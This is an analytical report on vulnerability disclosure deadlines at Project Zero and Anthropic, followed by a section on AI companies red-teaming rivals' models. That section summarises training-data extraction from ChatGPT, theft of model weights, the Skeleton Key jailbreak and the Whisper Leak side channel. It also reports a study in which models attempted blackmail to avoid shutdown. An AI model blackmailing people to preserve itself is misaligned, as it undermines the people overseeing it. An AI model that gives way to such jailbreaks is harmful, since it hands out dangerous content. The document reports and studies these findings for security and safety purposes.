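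Three days after Google's announcement, Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) also shortened the company's deadlines. Anthropic had been giving vendors and maintainers 90 days. For flaws it reports from 1 January 2027, they will get 30 days if the flaw is of high or critical severity and 45 days otherwise. IT之家's *AI找漏洞太快* (2026), a Chinese news report, adds further details:

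- If a maintainer hasn't replied within 15 days, Anthropic will ask an outside coordinator to step in.
- After a patch comes out, Anthropic will wait 30 days before it publishes the full technical details.
- Flaws already under attack keep their 7-day deadline.
- Anthropic will negotiate a longer schedule if a flaw affects critical infrastructure or if the fix requires a change to a technical standard.

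Both companies argue that AI has made it more likely that someone else will find the same flaw, but they respond differently. Anthropic sets its deadlines by severity, which Google refuses to do, and keeps a waiting period after the patch, which Google has dropped. If attackers can reconstruct a flaw from its patch almost at once, Anthropic's extra 30 days mainly keep information from defenders. Anthropic's rules also give it more discretion, because it has to grade each flaw and decide which vendors deserve a longer schedule. It could use either decision to help a business partner.

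The number of flaws Glasswing has helped to fix is in dispute. In *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), the security company VulnCheck examined the figures Anthropic published on 2 November. Anthropic counted 37,966 findings, of which it had made 7,349 public and marked 217 as fixed. Since early September, it had added nearly 12,000 findings but only 15 fixes.

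The 217 fixes equal about 4% of the 5,087 flaws that the ledger listed as disclosed to maintainers. Comparing them with all 37,966 findings would be misleading, because most of those are candidates that no outside reviewer has checked. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026) reports that reviewers had examined 6,376 findings and confirmed 94% of them.

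Even 4% may be too low. On 30 November, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) reported 629 confirmed patches for the same 5,087 flaws, or about 12%. Because the total had not changed, the difference probably comes from how Anthropic counts fixes rather than from a month of rapid patching. VulnCheck's search suggests that the ledger is also incomplete, since it found 442 published vulnerabilities that credit Anthropic, about twice the number marked as fixed. By any of these counts, maintainers have not yet fixed most of the flaws Anthropic has reported to them.

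The 94% confirmation rate may not apply to newer reports either. In October 2026 Anthropic launched a scanning service for open-source projects, which VulnCheck says leaves more of the checking to maintainers. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had rejected 19 of the service's 34 published reports, confirmed six as low-severity flaws and not yet assessed the other nine. One project is a small sample, but it shows how an AI company can report large totals while other people do much of the work of sorting real flaws from false ones. Both companies have a commercial interest here, since Anthropic sells the models that do the searching and benefits from large totals, and VulnCheck sells information about vulnerabilities.

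VulnCheck's figures also offer some support for shorter deadlines. Between September and November, the number of findings Anthropic marked as duplicates rose from 2 to more than 1,600. VulnCheck had warned that the longer a finding remains pending, the more likely someone else is to discover and fix the flaw first. Attackers could be finding the same flaws.

A shorter deadline doesn't give an open-source project more people to write patches. Project Zero has long argued that publishing unfixed flaws helps attackers little, but it based that argument on a small number of cases. By July 2025, it had published only 95 unpatched flaws in its history. Anthropic, which has a backlog of thousands of flaws, plans to start publishing unfixed ones under its new deadlines in January 2027.

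## What the record of software disclosures shows

Google's researchers expected deadlines to make vendors fix flaws faster, and they promised to hold Google to the same deadlines as everyone else. More than a decade of reports partly shows whether they were right and whether they kept their promise. Nearly all the figures on Project Zero come from the team itself, which also picks the targets and keeps the records.

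### How often vendors meet the deadline

In January 2020 Willis reported that vendors were meeting Google Project Zero's deadline for fixing flaws 97.7% of the time. On 29 July 2025 the team gave a slightly lower lifetime figure of 95.5%. By then it had published 95 of 2,131 flaws before users could get a patch.

The 2025 figure for flaws fixed "under the deadline" includes fixes that arrived in the 14-day grace period. Of the 1,927 flaws the team has counted since the grace period began in February 2015, vendors fixed 1,629 (85%) within 90 days and another 238 (12%) during the grace period. The team published the other 60 (3%) without a patch.

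Subtracting these from the lifetime totals leaves 204 earlier flaws, of which the team published 35 (17%) unpatched. The grace period accounts for most of the drop from 17% to 3%, since the share of flaws that missed the original 90 days fell only from 17% to 15%. Some vendors may have taken the extra two weeks only because they were available, so the 90-day comparison may understate vendors' progress. If Project Zero did make vendors much faster, most of the change probably came when it first set a deadline, but the team offers only its own recollections of the years before that.

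The 2025 percentages also leave out flaws that vendors declined to fix. Schoen (2022), writing for the team, counted these separately. Of the 376 flaws the team reported between 2019 and 2021, vendors had fixed 351 (93.4%), declined to fix 14 and left 11 open. A vendor can't keep a flaw secret by refusing to fix it, because the team publishes the details once the vendor says it won't issue a patch.

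### How long the fixes take

Schoen calculated that vendors took an average of 61 days to fix a flaw. The average fell from 67 days for flaws reported in 2019 to 52 days for those reported in 2021. The table gives the average for six vendors, with the number of flaws in parentheses. The later columns average the times that Google Project Zero listed for flaws it reported from June to December 2025 and in 2026 up to 3 November.

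| Vendor | 2019–2021 | June–December 2025 | 2026 to 3 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 44 days (56) | 143 days (6) | 50 days (6) |
| Apple | 69 days (84) | none listed | 52 days (11) |
| Microsoft | 83 days (80) | 90 days (12) | 14 days (2) |
| Samsung | 72 days (10) | 49 days (9) | 73 days (10) |
| Adobe | 65 days (19) | 42 days (7) | 48 days (9) |
| Linux | 25 days (25) | none listed | 21 days (5) |

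The recent averages are based on very few data points. Apple's 11 fixes in 2026 arrived on three dates, eight of them on the same day, so they are closer to three observations than eleven. The lists also contain small errors. One Microsoft flaw appears twice, and one Pixel flaw has a listed fix time of 98 days although its dates are 90 days apart. A few entries have no fix date and may be flaws the vendor declined to fix.

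A vendor can appear to have become faster or slower at fixing flaws because researchers examined different products. Oracle took an average of 109 days to fix seven flaws in the earlier period and 36 days to fix each of five in 2026. But those five were all in one product, VirtualBox, and Oracle patched them together. Schoen gave the same warning about the earlier figures, because individual researchers largely decide what the team examines.

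Microsoft normally releases security patches once a month, on what it calls Patch Tuesday, so users may wait four more weeks for a patch finished just after one of these dates. Schoen suspected that this schedule explained both Microsoft's high average and its heavy use of the grace period, which it needed for 15 of its 80 fixes.

The averages also omit unfixed flaws, which makes a slow vendor look faster than it is. Google's 2026 average of 50 days covers only the six flaws it had fixed. Another five were past their deadline and still open on 3 November, aged 132 to 231 days. Counting those five at their age on that date already brings Google's average to 119 days. The same adjustment raises Samsung's average only from 73 to 75.

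### Whether deadlines make vendors faster

These figures don't show what vendors would have done without a deadline, because Project Zero gives every vendor one. Project Zero says that one vendor's response time improved by 40% over seven years on the same product and that another doubled the regularity of its updates, but it doesn't name either vendor. Schoen acknowledged that vendors may act faster on the team's reports than on other people's, partly because they expect the team to publish.

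The Zero Day Initiative provides a better test because it worked for years without a general deadline. On 4 August 2010 it announced that it would start publishing after six months. *Are Vulnerability Disclosure Deadlines Justified?* (McQueen, Wright and Wellman, 2011) compared 56 flaws from an 87-day period that began about nine months before the announcement with 81 flaws from the 87 days after it. The share that took longer than six months fell from 52% to 26%, and a difference that large would rarely arise by chance. The median time fell from 190 days to 118.

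The deadline also had a drawback: the Initiative announced 12 of the 81 later flaws without a patch, compared with only one of the 56 earlier ones. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the Initiative's rule, because Google and the security company Rapid7 announced their own deadlines the same summer.

In a larger study, *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010) found that publicly disclosing a flaw makes the vendor nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. For example, if a vendor has a 1% chance of releasing a patch on each day that the flaw stays secret, it has about a 26% chance of releasing one within 30 days. If disclosure raises the daily chance to 2.5%, the 30-day chance rises to about 53%.

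This result may depend on how the data are analyzed. The Shape of Code (2016), a blog on software engineering evidence, plotted how long the flaws in the same study went unpatched and questioned the popular belief that publicity makes vendors patch faster. The mix of flaws could explain the disagreement. Arora and colleagues also found that vendors respond faster to severe flaws, so if finders tend to keep severe flaws private, a simple plot will make the private group look faster even when publicity helps. In any case, the study measured the effect of publication itself, while a deadline is meant to work before publication, through the threat of it.

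Shortening an existing deadline seems to do less than introducing one. The Zero Day Initiative had cut its limit to 120 days by early 2015, Lemos reported, and its manager of vulnerability research said that the deadlines gave vendors an extra push. But Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026) examined 1,417 of the Initiative's advisories for *SoK*, a review of how AI is changing vulnerability research. They found that the median fix time was between 96 and 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026. That is close to the median of 118 days that McQueen and colleagues found under the six-month limit, so cutting the limit by a third had no obvious effect on the typical case. The figures aren't strictly comparable, though, because the older one includes flaws announced without a patch.

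The flat trend also casts doubt on how much of the improvement in Project Zero's data between 2019 and 2021 reflects the wider industry. Vendors appeared to speed up by 15 days in that data but hardly at all in the Initiative's. Project Zero may have moved to easier targets, or vendors may have learned to prioritize its reports.

Google plans to cut its deadline to 30 days by 2028. In 2011, when vendors had fixed only about 17% of the Initiative's flaws within 60 days, McQueen and colleagues doubted that deadlines of 45 or 60 days were practical. On Project Zero's 2026 list, vendors had resolved only 19 of 85 flaws within 30 days, excluding 22 open reports that were less than 30 days old on 3 November. Unless vendors become much faster, Project Zero will publish many more unpatched flaws than before.

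### Whether Google gets easier treatment

Google products accounted for 60 of the 376 flaws (16%) that the team reported from 2019 to 2021. They made up 8 of 39 (21%) on the 2025 list and 14 of 107 (13%) on the 2026 list. The team clearly reports flaws in its own employer's products. It is harder to say whether these shares are high enough, because nobody knows what share of the world's serious flaws is in Google's software.

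Counts also depend on how vendors package their products. Between 2019 and 2021 Schoen counted 76 flaws in Apple's phone software and 6 in Google's Pixel phones. He attributed the gap mainly to packaging. Apple ships its browser and messaging app as part of the operating system, whereas Google updates many Android apps separately through its store, and Schoen left those out. The explanation is plausible, but it comes from a Google employee, and his figures don't show how many flaws including those apps would add.

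From 2019 to 2021, Google took an average of 44 days to fix a flaw, compared with 69 for Apple and 83 for Microsoft, but Chrome accounts for most of that lead. Schoen separately reported that Google released fixes for 40 Chrome flaws in about 30 days on average. If those 40 are among the 56 Google flaws in his main table, the other 16 took almost 80 days on average, slightly longer than Apple's flaws.

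Google did much worse on the recent lists. Three flaws in BigWave, a video driver in its Pixel phones, took about 200 days each to fix, longer than anything else on the 2025 list. In 2026, of the 11 flaws that Google had either fixed or left unfixed past the 90-day deadline, it fixed only 5 in time. All the other vendors together fixed 49 of 52 in time.

The team doesn't appear to have relaxed its deadlines for Google, though. None of the ten extensions it acknowledges was for a flaw specific to a Google product, and the BigWave flaws stayed on the list while they were more than 100 days late. The lists don't give the date the team made each technical report public, so they don't show whether it published every overdue Google flaw on day 90. To confirm that, an outsider would have to check each entry as its deadline passed.

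Google's engineers could also favour Project Zero by giving their colleagues' reports special attention. Lbath and colleagues found that Chrome took a median of 50 days to fix flaws from outside reporters between 2020 and 2023. The 30-day average for Project Zero's reports is much shorter, although it covers slightly different years. The flaws Project Zero found may have been more serious, or its reports clearer. But if familiarity helped, Chrome's results are weaker evidence of how Google treats outside reporters.

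The largest gap in the record concerns work that produced no report. If Project Zero's researchers spent a year on Apple's image code and a week on Google's, they would probably find more flaws in Apple's even if both were equally bad. Readers couldn't tell from the lists of reported flaws whether Apple's code was worse or had only been studied longer. The lists also can't show whether a researcher avoided a sensitive Google product, or told a colleague about a flaw there informally instead of filing a report with a deadline. Such choices wouldn't appear in data on fix times or missed deadlines.

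### Microsoft and the Windows flaws of January 2015

The first major dispute about Project Zero's impartiality came six months after Google announced the team. On 13 October 2014 Project Zero reported a flaw in Windows 8.1 that could let an ordinary user gain administrator privileges, according to CRN's *Microsoft Exec Scolds Google For Security Vulnerability Disclosure 'Gotcha'*. Microsoft planned to release a fix on Tuesday 13 January 2015 and asked Google to wait. The 90-day disclosure deadline expired on Sunday 11 January, and Google published the details that day.

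Chris Betz, who ran Microsoft's security response centre, replied in *A Call for Better Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2015) that the decision felt "less like principles and more like a 'gotcha'" and that customers might suffer for it. Microsoft's researchers also found flaws in competitors' products, but he thought it would be wrong for them to set a competitor a deadline and then publish before a fix existed. Microsoft allowed exceptions, such as when a vendor failed to respond or attackers were already using the flaw.

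Betz also claimed, without giving numbers, that attackers exploit almost none of the flaws that finders report privately before a fix is available, and far more of those published early. Willis later disagreed, saying that the team regularly found flaws that attackers had already discovered and used. Each company was generalising from the attacks it could detect, and careful attackers try not to leave evidence. Google's refusal to wait two days exposed users for little benefit if private flaws are rarely exploited, but if attackers often know about them already, Microsoft's preferred approach would leave users exposed for longer without telling them.

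The security blog Errata Security's *A Call for Better Vulnerability Response* (2015) argued that Microsoft had forced its own self-serving disclosure policy on the industry ten years earlier, when it employed or hired much of the security profession and could withhold business from its critics. This doesn't justify Google's timing, but it suggests that letting the vendor set the disclosure date is no more neutral than letting a rival set it.

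The grace period that Google added the following month would have covered the Windows flaw. Microsoft therefore got most of what it had asked for in this case, but the rule applied to every vendor and Google kept the final deadline.

### Microsoft's criticism of Chrome in 2017

In March 2017, Schneier on Security's *Google Discloses Details of an Unpatched Microsoft Vulnerability* (2017) noted that Google's Project Zero had published two unpatched Microsoft flaws within about a week, and raised the question of what competitive pressure the team was under to find embarrassing flaws. According to WinBuzzer's *Microsoft Finds Google Chrome Vulnerability* (2017), Microsoft's Offensive Security Research team then found a serious flaw in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs programs embedded in web pages, and sent Google a working exploit on 14 September 2017.

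Google fixed the flaw that same month. SecurityWeek reported that Google also paid the Microsoft researchers $15,837 for this and other discoveries, and that they planned to give the money to charity. When Microsoft published its account in October, it objected that Google had put the corrected source code on GitHub, a public site for sharing code, before Chrome users received the new version. This gave attackers time to use the flaw against people who still had the old version.

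In a passage quoted by Wccftech, Microsoft wrote that Chrome had remained vulnerable for nearly a month after the fix became public. Google learned about the V8 flaw on 14 September and patched it before the end of the month, so the passage can't describe that flaw. Microsoft was presumably citing another flaw as an example of the same problem. It contrasted this with its own Edge browser, saying it kept such fixes private until customers had the update.

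Project Zero's own data later supported the criticism. Schoen found that Chrome's developers took an average of 5 days to put a fix in the public code and another 25 to deliver it to users. The second delay was 61 days for Apple's WebKit browser engine and 21 days for Firefox, whose developers deliberately waited to make fixes public. Project Zero says that publishing fixed source code usually amounts to publishing the flaw. By that standard, Google was disclosing Chrome flaws, on average, more than three weeks before its users had a fix.

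Google answers, in Project Zero's general guidance, that open-source projects and their users are best placed to decide how to distribute patches. Chrome shortened its release cycle from six weeks to four. Schoen welcomed the change but didn't present it as a response to Microsoft. Naked Security's *Microsoft tears into Chrome security as patching feud continues* concluded that everybody gained from the two companies trying to outdo each other. Users got a safer browser regardless of Microsoft's motive.

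### Apple and the 2019 iPhone attacks

A technically accurate report can still give readers the wrong impression. On 29 August 2019, Project Zero described hacked websites that had been installing spyware on visitors' iPhones. The attackers had used 14 flaws, some for years, and Apple had released the last patches that February. Segarra (2019), in *Apple Accuses Google of ‘Stoking Fear Among All iPhone Users’*, wrote that the attacks might have compromised thousands of people a week.

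Apple responded on 6 September that the attack was narrowly focused and involved fewer than a dozen websites aimed at Uighurs, a mostly Muslim minority in China, according to MacRumors' *Apple Disputes Some Details of Google's Project Zero Report* (2019). It accused Google, whose report came six months after the patches, of creating a false impression of mass exploitation. Google stood by its research. Others thought Apple was misleading people, and BetaNews' *Apple criticized for insensitively downplaying Google's iOS vulnerability revelations* reported complaints that it was playing down the surveillance of a persecuted group.

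The two descriptions are compatible. If ten websites each infected 500 phones a week, the attackers would reach 5,000 people a week. Nearly all of those people could belong to one minority, in which case most iPhone owners would have been in little danger while that minority faced something close to mass surveillance.

More awkwardly for Google, the same sites had also tried to attack Android phones, according to TechCentral.ie's *Apple responds to Google security vulnerabilities report* (2019). A reader who heard only about the iPhone attacks might have decided to buy a phone that runs Google's software, which the attackers were also targeting. It is unclear whether Project Zero knew about the Android attacks when it published, but its report would have had much the same effect on Apple's reputation either way.

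Apple disputed how many people the attackers had reached and how Google had described the flaws, but didn't deny that the flaws were real. Outsiders couldn't settle either dispute by running the exploit. The team's deadline didn't help, because it controls when a report comes out, not how the report frames the finding.

### The long embargo on Meltdown and Spectre

Meltdown and Spectre posed a different problem for Project Zero's disclosure rules because nobody could replace all the affected processors. The flaws let one program read data that belonged to another, which was especially dangerous in data centres where many customers share a machine. Project Zero reported them to the chip makers Intel, AMD and Arm on 1 June 2017 and waited 216 days before publishing. The chip makers had to work with operating system developers and cloud companies on changes that often slowed computers down.

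The companies planned to announce the flaws together on 9 January 2018, but went public on 3 January after outsiders noticed unusual changes to the Linux operating system and began to work out why. Those involved had a good case for waiting, since a strict 90-day deadline would have expired in August 2017 and left most of the world's computers exposed. But smaller cloud companies and operating system projects that hadn't been told had little or no time to prepare.

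Google, which ran a large cloud business on the affected chips, had time to protect its own systems before the announcement, while some of its smaller competitors didn't know there was a problem. Leaving its customers exposed would have been reckless, but its researchers' discovery gave Google a head start that the team's usual rules are meant to prevent.

Project Zero now objects to sharing reports in confidence, partly because the criteria for choosing recipients are inconsistent, which was one of the main complaints about Meltdown and Spectre. It also says it intends to hold hardware makers to the same deadlines as software vendors. The deadline exception for Meltdown and Spectre may have been right for users, but it required Google to help decide which companies learned about a serious threat first.

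### FFmpeg and Google's AI-found flaws

In the earlier disputes, large companies had the resources to argue about a few days. Volunteers do much of the maintenance on FFmpeg, a free collection of code for playing and converting audio and video that many commercial products depend on. In autumn 2025 they publicly criticised Google after its AI system Big Sleep found a memory flaw in FFmpeg's code for an obscure video format from 1990s computer games.

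The maintainers fixed the flaw but objected that Google, one of the world's richest companies, was using expensive technology to create urgent work for volunteers on code that hardly anyone used. They wanted Google to send patches with its reports or help pay for the work. Google's defenders replied that the flaw existed whether or not anyone reported it. An attacker could send someone a malicious file in the old format, and a program that included the code might open it automatically.

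Google's early notices added to the pressure. They covered open-source projects as well as commercial vendors (Willis, 2025), so volunteers could find their project's name and deadline on a public list soon after receiving a report.

The fix rate is a poor measure of this burden. By October 2026 maintainers had fixed 82 of Big Sleep's 87 reported flaws (94%), according to Lbath and colleagues, about the same share as for Project Zero's human researchers. They had fixed a much smaller share of the reports that other AI systems sent in large numbers. For Anthropic's reports, the share was 25% when an outside firm had reviewed the report and 5% when Anthropic had sent it directly. Lbath and colleagues caution that these programmes differ in the age, severity and accuracy of their reports. Careful reports seem easier to act on, but a high fix rate could also mean that volunteers felt obliged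 to make the fixes.

Google kept its deadlines for volunteer projects after the quarrel, but the dispute exposed a weakness in the promise to treat everyone equally. The same 90-day deadline is a modest demand on Microsoft and can be a heavy one on an unpaid maintainer with a job.

### Control over targets, access, method and publication

None of the vendors in these disputes could have stopped the research by withholding access. Google could test Windows computers and iPhones that it owned, and Microsoft could read Chrome's source code. Either company could publish a harsh report and still examine the next version.

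The vendors also had little basis for disputing the method. Microsoft, Google, Apple and FFmpeg all patched the flaws, and none argued that the attacks didn't work. The serious factual disputes were about things an exploit can't prove, such as how many people attackers had reached or how often attackers discover flaws that researchers have kept private.

Control over publication caused most of the trouble. Google seemed hostile when it refused to delay publication in January 2015. It later waited seven months to publish Meltdown and Spectre, and had to choose whom to trust. The grace period was a better compromise because Google announced it publicly and offered it to every vendor. Vendors can influence a competitor's rules through public changes like this without weakening its independence, whereas a private exemption for one vendor would be hard to distinguish from a favour.

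Project Zero's choice of targets remains the hardest thing to check. The team could make this easier by publishing which products its researchers examined and roughly how long they spent on each, even when they found nothing.

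## Researchers at AI companies who attacked rivals' models

Researchers at AI companies have also attacked competitors' models without any agreement that those competitors could test their employers' models in return. This is the closest AI counterpart to Project Zero's work, although most of it has come from separate research projects rather than a permanent team with a published disclosure deadline.

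### Two papers from Google DeepMind

On 11 July 2023, Milad Nasr of Google DeepMind noticed that OpenAI's ChatGPT responded oddly to an unusual prompt. Three weeks later, he and his colleagues found that long passages of its output also appeared in a public dataset that researchers use to train language models, which showed that ChatGPT was repeating its training data word for word.

Language models generally memorise some of their training text, which matters if that text is private or under copyright. ChatGPT had seemed to reveal almost none in ordinary tests, probably because OpenAI had trained it to act as a helpful assistant. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) describes an attack that made ChatGPT stop responding as an assistant and produce raw web-like text, in which memorised passages appeared about 150 times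 as often as in its usual responses. The team spent about $200 on queries and recovered more than 10,000 distinct passages, including personal information about dozens of people.

The team could show this without OpenAI's help and without asking readers to take much on trust. It compared the output with nine terabytes of web text and counted only matches of at least 50 tokens (words or parts of words). To see how often such matches arise by chance, it also checked news articles newer than the largest training datasets and found no overlap longer than 25 tokens, apart from quotations.

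The team sent OpenAI a draft on 30 August and published on 28 November, 90 days later. The wait carried some risk because several outsiders had independently noticed the same odd behaviour in early August, although they didn't realise that the text was training data.

The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI had worked with the researchers to mitigate the flaw, but that the attack still had some effect on a version of the model in Microsoft's Azure cloud. 404 Media, another news site, found that ChatGPT had begun to flag the researchers' type of prompt as a violation of its terms of service. This may deter people from casually copying the attack, but it also means that anyone who tries to reproduce the finding violates the terms.

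In a companion post, *Extracting Training Data from ChatGPT*, the team pointed out that a filter can block one prompt, but the model still contains the memorised text and a different prompt may extract it. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models* (Nasr, Rando and colleagues, 2025) describes two attacks that undo a model's assistant training and recover thousands of training examples, so blocking a single prompt is unlikely to be enough.

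The 2023 paper provides less evidence on whether ChatGPT was worse than Google's own products. The researchers wrote that their attack worked on no other commercial model they had tested. But their main comparisons cover models from OpenAI, Meta, Mistral and others, and none from Google, so readers can't see how hard the team tried to break Google's models. The tone of the companion post wasn't neutral. The researchers wrote that it was "wild to us that our attack works" and that someone should have found the problem earlier.

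In the second paper, *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini, Paleka and colleagues used commercial models' answers to work out some of the models' weights, which are trade secrets.

At each step, a language model converts an internal list of numbers into a score for every token it might produce next. If the list has 2,000 entries and the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, the 100,000 scores can vary in only 2,000 independent ways. Anyone who collects slightly more than 2,000 full sets of scores can count those ways and learn the length of the list, which is a clue to the model's overall size. With further calculation, they can also recover the table of numbers used for the conversion, apart from an ambiguity that no amount of querying can remove.

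The team asked OpenAI for permission before extracting anything. It recovered the whole table for two older models, ada and babbage, for less than $20. For two versions of GPT-3.5, it measured only the length of the list, which cost up to $200 for one and $800 for the other. It did not extract the table for either version, to protect OpenAI's security. OpenAI confirmed that the lengths were correct and asked the team not to publish the GPT-3.5 figures. The team agreed and deleted its data.

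The paper discloses that Google's PaLM-2 had the same weakness, but the only commercial models the team had advance permission to attack were the five from OpenAI. Nine of the 14 authors worked at Google DeepMind, so Google's researchers published measurements of a rival's models and none of their employer's. One author worked at OpenAI, which makes a hostile motive less likely.

According to the team's post of the same name, *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), the researchers notified vendors in December 2023. After 90 days Google changed its API, and OpenAI followed on 3 March 2024, shortly before the paper came out. Both companies limited how two optional settings could be used together, which made the attack much more expensive but not impossible. Anthropic had never offered one of those settings, so the attack didn't work on its models.

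OpenAI's cooperation made the result more credible, because outsiders had no other way to check the sizes. It also let OpenAI decide whether the experiment took place and which numbers were published. The agreement kept the GPT-3.5 sizes from the public, but the researchers who had measured them, most of whom worked for a competitor, could still remember them after the data was deleted.

### Microsoft's disclosures about several developers at once

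In April and May 2024, Microsoft tested a multi-message jailbreak that, when it succeeds, makes a model answer forbidden requests directly. Microsoft's *Mitigating Skeleton Key, a new type of generative AI jailbreak technique* lists seven models from Meta, Google, OpenAI, Mistral, Anthropic and Cohere that complied fully with requests on subjects such as explosives, bioweapons and self-harm. OpenAI's GPT-4 resisted the jailbreak except in a configuration that most users can't access.

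Microsoft said it had told the other vendors before publication, but it gave no date for the notices and no success rates for the attack. It described only its own fixes, which included updates to its Copilot assistants, so readers can't tell whether any of the six developers changed a model in response. Microsoft had developed none of the models on the list. It also sells the filters it recommended as a defence, so, like Cisco and Trend Micro, it has a commercial reason to publicise weaknesses in other companies' products. Microsoft added the attack to PyRIT, its testing tool, which helps others check the claim on models they can access.

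Its second disclosure was much more detailed. In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) studied a privacy flaw in how chatbots deliver answers. A chatbot usually sends an answer a few words at a time. Encryption hides the words but not the size and timing of each piece, so an internet provider or a government that watches the connection may be able to guess the subject.

The two Microsoft researchers tested 28 models. They sent each model 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal, repeating each version many times, along with 11,716 unrelated questions. They then trained software to tell the two kinds of traffic apart. The software scored above 98% for 17 of the models, on a measure where 100% means perfect separation.

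They also projected that if only one conversation in 10,000 concerned the chosen subject, an eavesdropper could catch up to 20% of those conversations for 17 models without a false alarm. This projection is less reliable than the basic finding because a set of 11,716 unrelated questions is too small to rule out a false-alarm rate of one in 10,000. At that rate, if the software caught 20% of the target conversations, only about one flag in six would be correct. McDonald and Bar Or advise a conservative reading.

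A DeepSeek model that Microsoft hosted was among the easiest to spy on, while Microsoft's own Phi model was among the hardest, close to two models from Amazon. The researchers would probably have left out the DeepSeek result if they had wanted to flatter their employer. They also published their code.

They began to notify providers in June 2025 and waited until November to publish. By then the responses were as follows:

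| Provider | Response |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | Added protection in August: text of random length in each piece of an answer |
| xAI | Added protection in August |
| Mistral | Added protection in September, with a similar effect to OpenAI's |
| Microsoft | Added protection in October, using OpenAI's method |
| Others, unnamed | Some declined to make changes and some never replied |

Microsoft was the last of the four companies to act, although its own researchers had found the flaw. When they tested the protection on one Microsoft-hosted model, the attack's score fell only from 97.5% to 92.9%. By their own assessment, the attack was probably no longer a practical risk.

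Microsoft praised an "industry-wide response" in its public announcement, *Whisper Leak* (2025), but left out the refusals that its researchers had reported in their paper. Neither document names the providers that refused, so their customers don't know that they may need to take precautions. Project Zero's rules would have made those names public.

### Developers that rank rivals beside their own models

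A developer can also run the same test on many companies' models and publish a ranking. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic gave 16 models access to a fictional company's email. In one scenario, the emails showed that an executive planned to shut the model down and was having an affair. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash each attempted blackmail in 96% of runs, compared with 80% for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta.

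OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini did far better, at 9% and 1%. But these two models often misunderstood the original scenario, so the researchers adapted it for them, and their figures aren't directly comparable with the other models'.

Anthropic published a study in which its own leading model tied for the worst result. This makes the study more believable than one in which the publisher's model does best, although Anthropic may also benefit from a reputation for candour.

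In October 2025, Anthropic released Petri, a free auditing tool in which one model plays the user and tries to draw bad behaviour out of the model under test, and another model scores the conversation. In a trial on 14 models with 111 starting instructions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest overall score for misaligned behaviour, narrowly ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5. Anthropic had already used early versions of Petri on its own models before releasing them, which gave it a chance its rivals lacked to correct the kinds of failure that Petri detects. Claude's small lead is therefore weak evidence that it is safer in general.

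Anthropic published the code for both studies. Outsiders can rerun them and replace the models that Petri uses as user and judge, if they have accounts with the developers and the same versions are still available.

In 2026, developers also scored competitors on some tests in their system cards, the reports they publish with new models. These comparisons deserve less weight than a study with public code, because the developer picks the tests and the rivals when it is launching a product, and outsiders can repeat only the tests whose prompts and scoring rules it has released.

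### Accounts that the owner can close

Unlike Project Zero, which can examine an iPhone in private, a tester of a hosted model has to send every prompt to the developer's computers. The developer can see what the tester is looking for, change the model partway through the testing, or close the tester's account.

Researchers don't need an account with a rival company to test a model it has released for download. Nasr and colleagues could run Meta's LLaMA and a Mistral model this way. A successful test of a hosted model may be impossible to repeat. OpenAI has retired ada and babbage and changed the API, so nobody can rerun the 2024 extraction attack on them under the original conditions.

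Terms of service are a further obstacle because they ban many of the prompts that a safety test needs. A tester who asks for instructions for making a weapon, to see whether the model refuses, looks much like a user who wants the weapon. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reports that companies have suspended researchers' accounts without warning, explanation or a chance to appeal. Researchers who depend on those accounts for other work may choose less sensitive topics or share their findings only with close contacts.

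Some companies run special access programmes for researchers, but Longpre and colleagues describe a strong impression that knowing someone at OpenAI helps applicants get in. They base their account of these problems on informal discussions among researchers rather than a survey, so it shows that the problems exist but not how common they are.

### Terms that restrict competitors

Competitors face an extra restriction. Anthropic's commercial terms forbid customers to use its services "to build a competing product or service", to train competing models without its approval, or to reverse engineer the services. On 1 August 2025, Anthropic announced that it had withdrawn OpenAI's access to Claude under these terms. *Claude API Controversy* (Crouse, 2025) reports that Anthropic objected that OpenAI's technical staff had been using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, in the run-up to GPT-5's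 launch. OpenAI replied that companies routinely evaluate each other's systems to measure progress and improve safety.

Anthropic said that it would still give OpenAI access for benchmarking and safety evaluations, and the two companies published the results of their joint trial later that month. But safety testing is hard to separate from product development. The Decoder's *Anthropic blocks OpenAI from accessing Claude models over alleged contract breach* describes OpenAI's tests as comparing Claude with OpenAI's own models on coding, creative writing, and prompts about self-harm, defamation and child sexual abuse material. If Claude handled the self-harm prompts better, OpenAI would have learned something about safety and also how to improve GPT-5 before launch. Under the exception Anthropic described, Anthropic decides which of these purposes counts when it grants access.

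Earlier in 2025, Anthropic had also cut off access to its models for Windsurf, a maker of coding tools, because of rumours that OpenAI might buy it.

The ban on training competing models is meant to prevent distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of a stronger one. A careful safety test collects the same kind of outputs. Testing for 100 rare behaviours, at about 300 runs each, would yield about 30,000 of the rival's answers, and the rival can't tell from its records whether the tester will score them, train on them, or both.

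The tester could promise to delete the outputs, as the Google DeepMind team did in 2024. Keeping that promise would prevent distillation, but the tester would still know the rival model's strengths and weaknesses.

A developer can also cite distillation as a convenient reason to turn away an unwelcome tester. That reason would be more convincing if the developer applied the same limits to friendly evaluators and large customers, who can collect just as many answers.

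### Proposals for a safe harbour

Longpre and colleagues propose that AI developers make two promises to people who test their models in good faith. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would not sue researchers who follow its rules for reporting flaws. Under a technical safe harbour, it would not suspend their accounts for the testing. To keep criminals from exploiting this, the company could let universities or nonprofits vouch for researchers, or it could explain each suspension and hear appeals.

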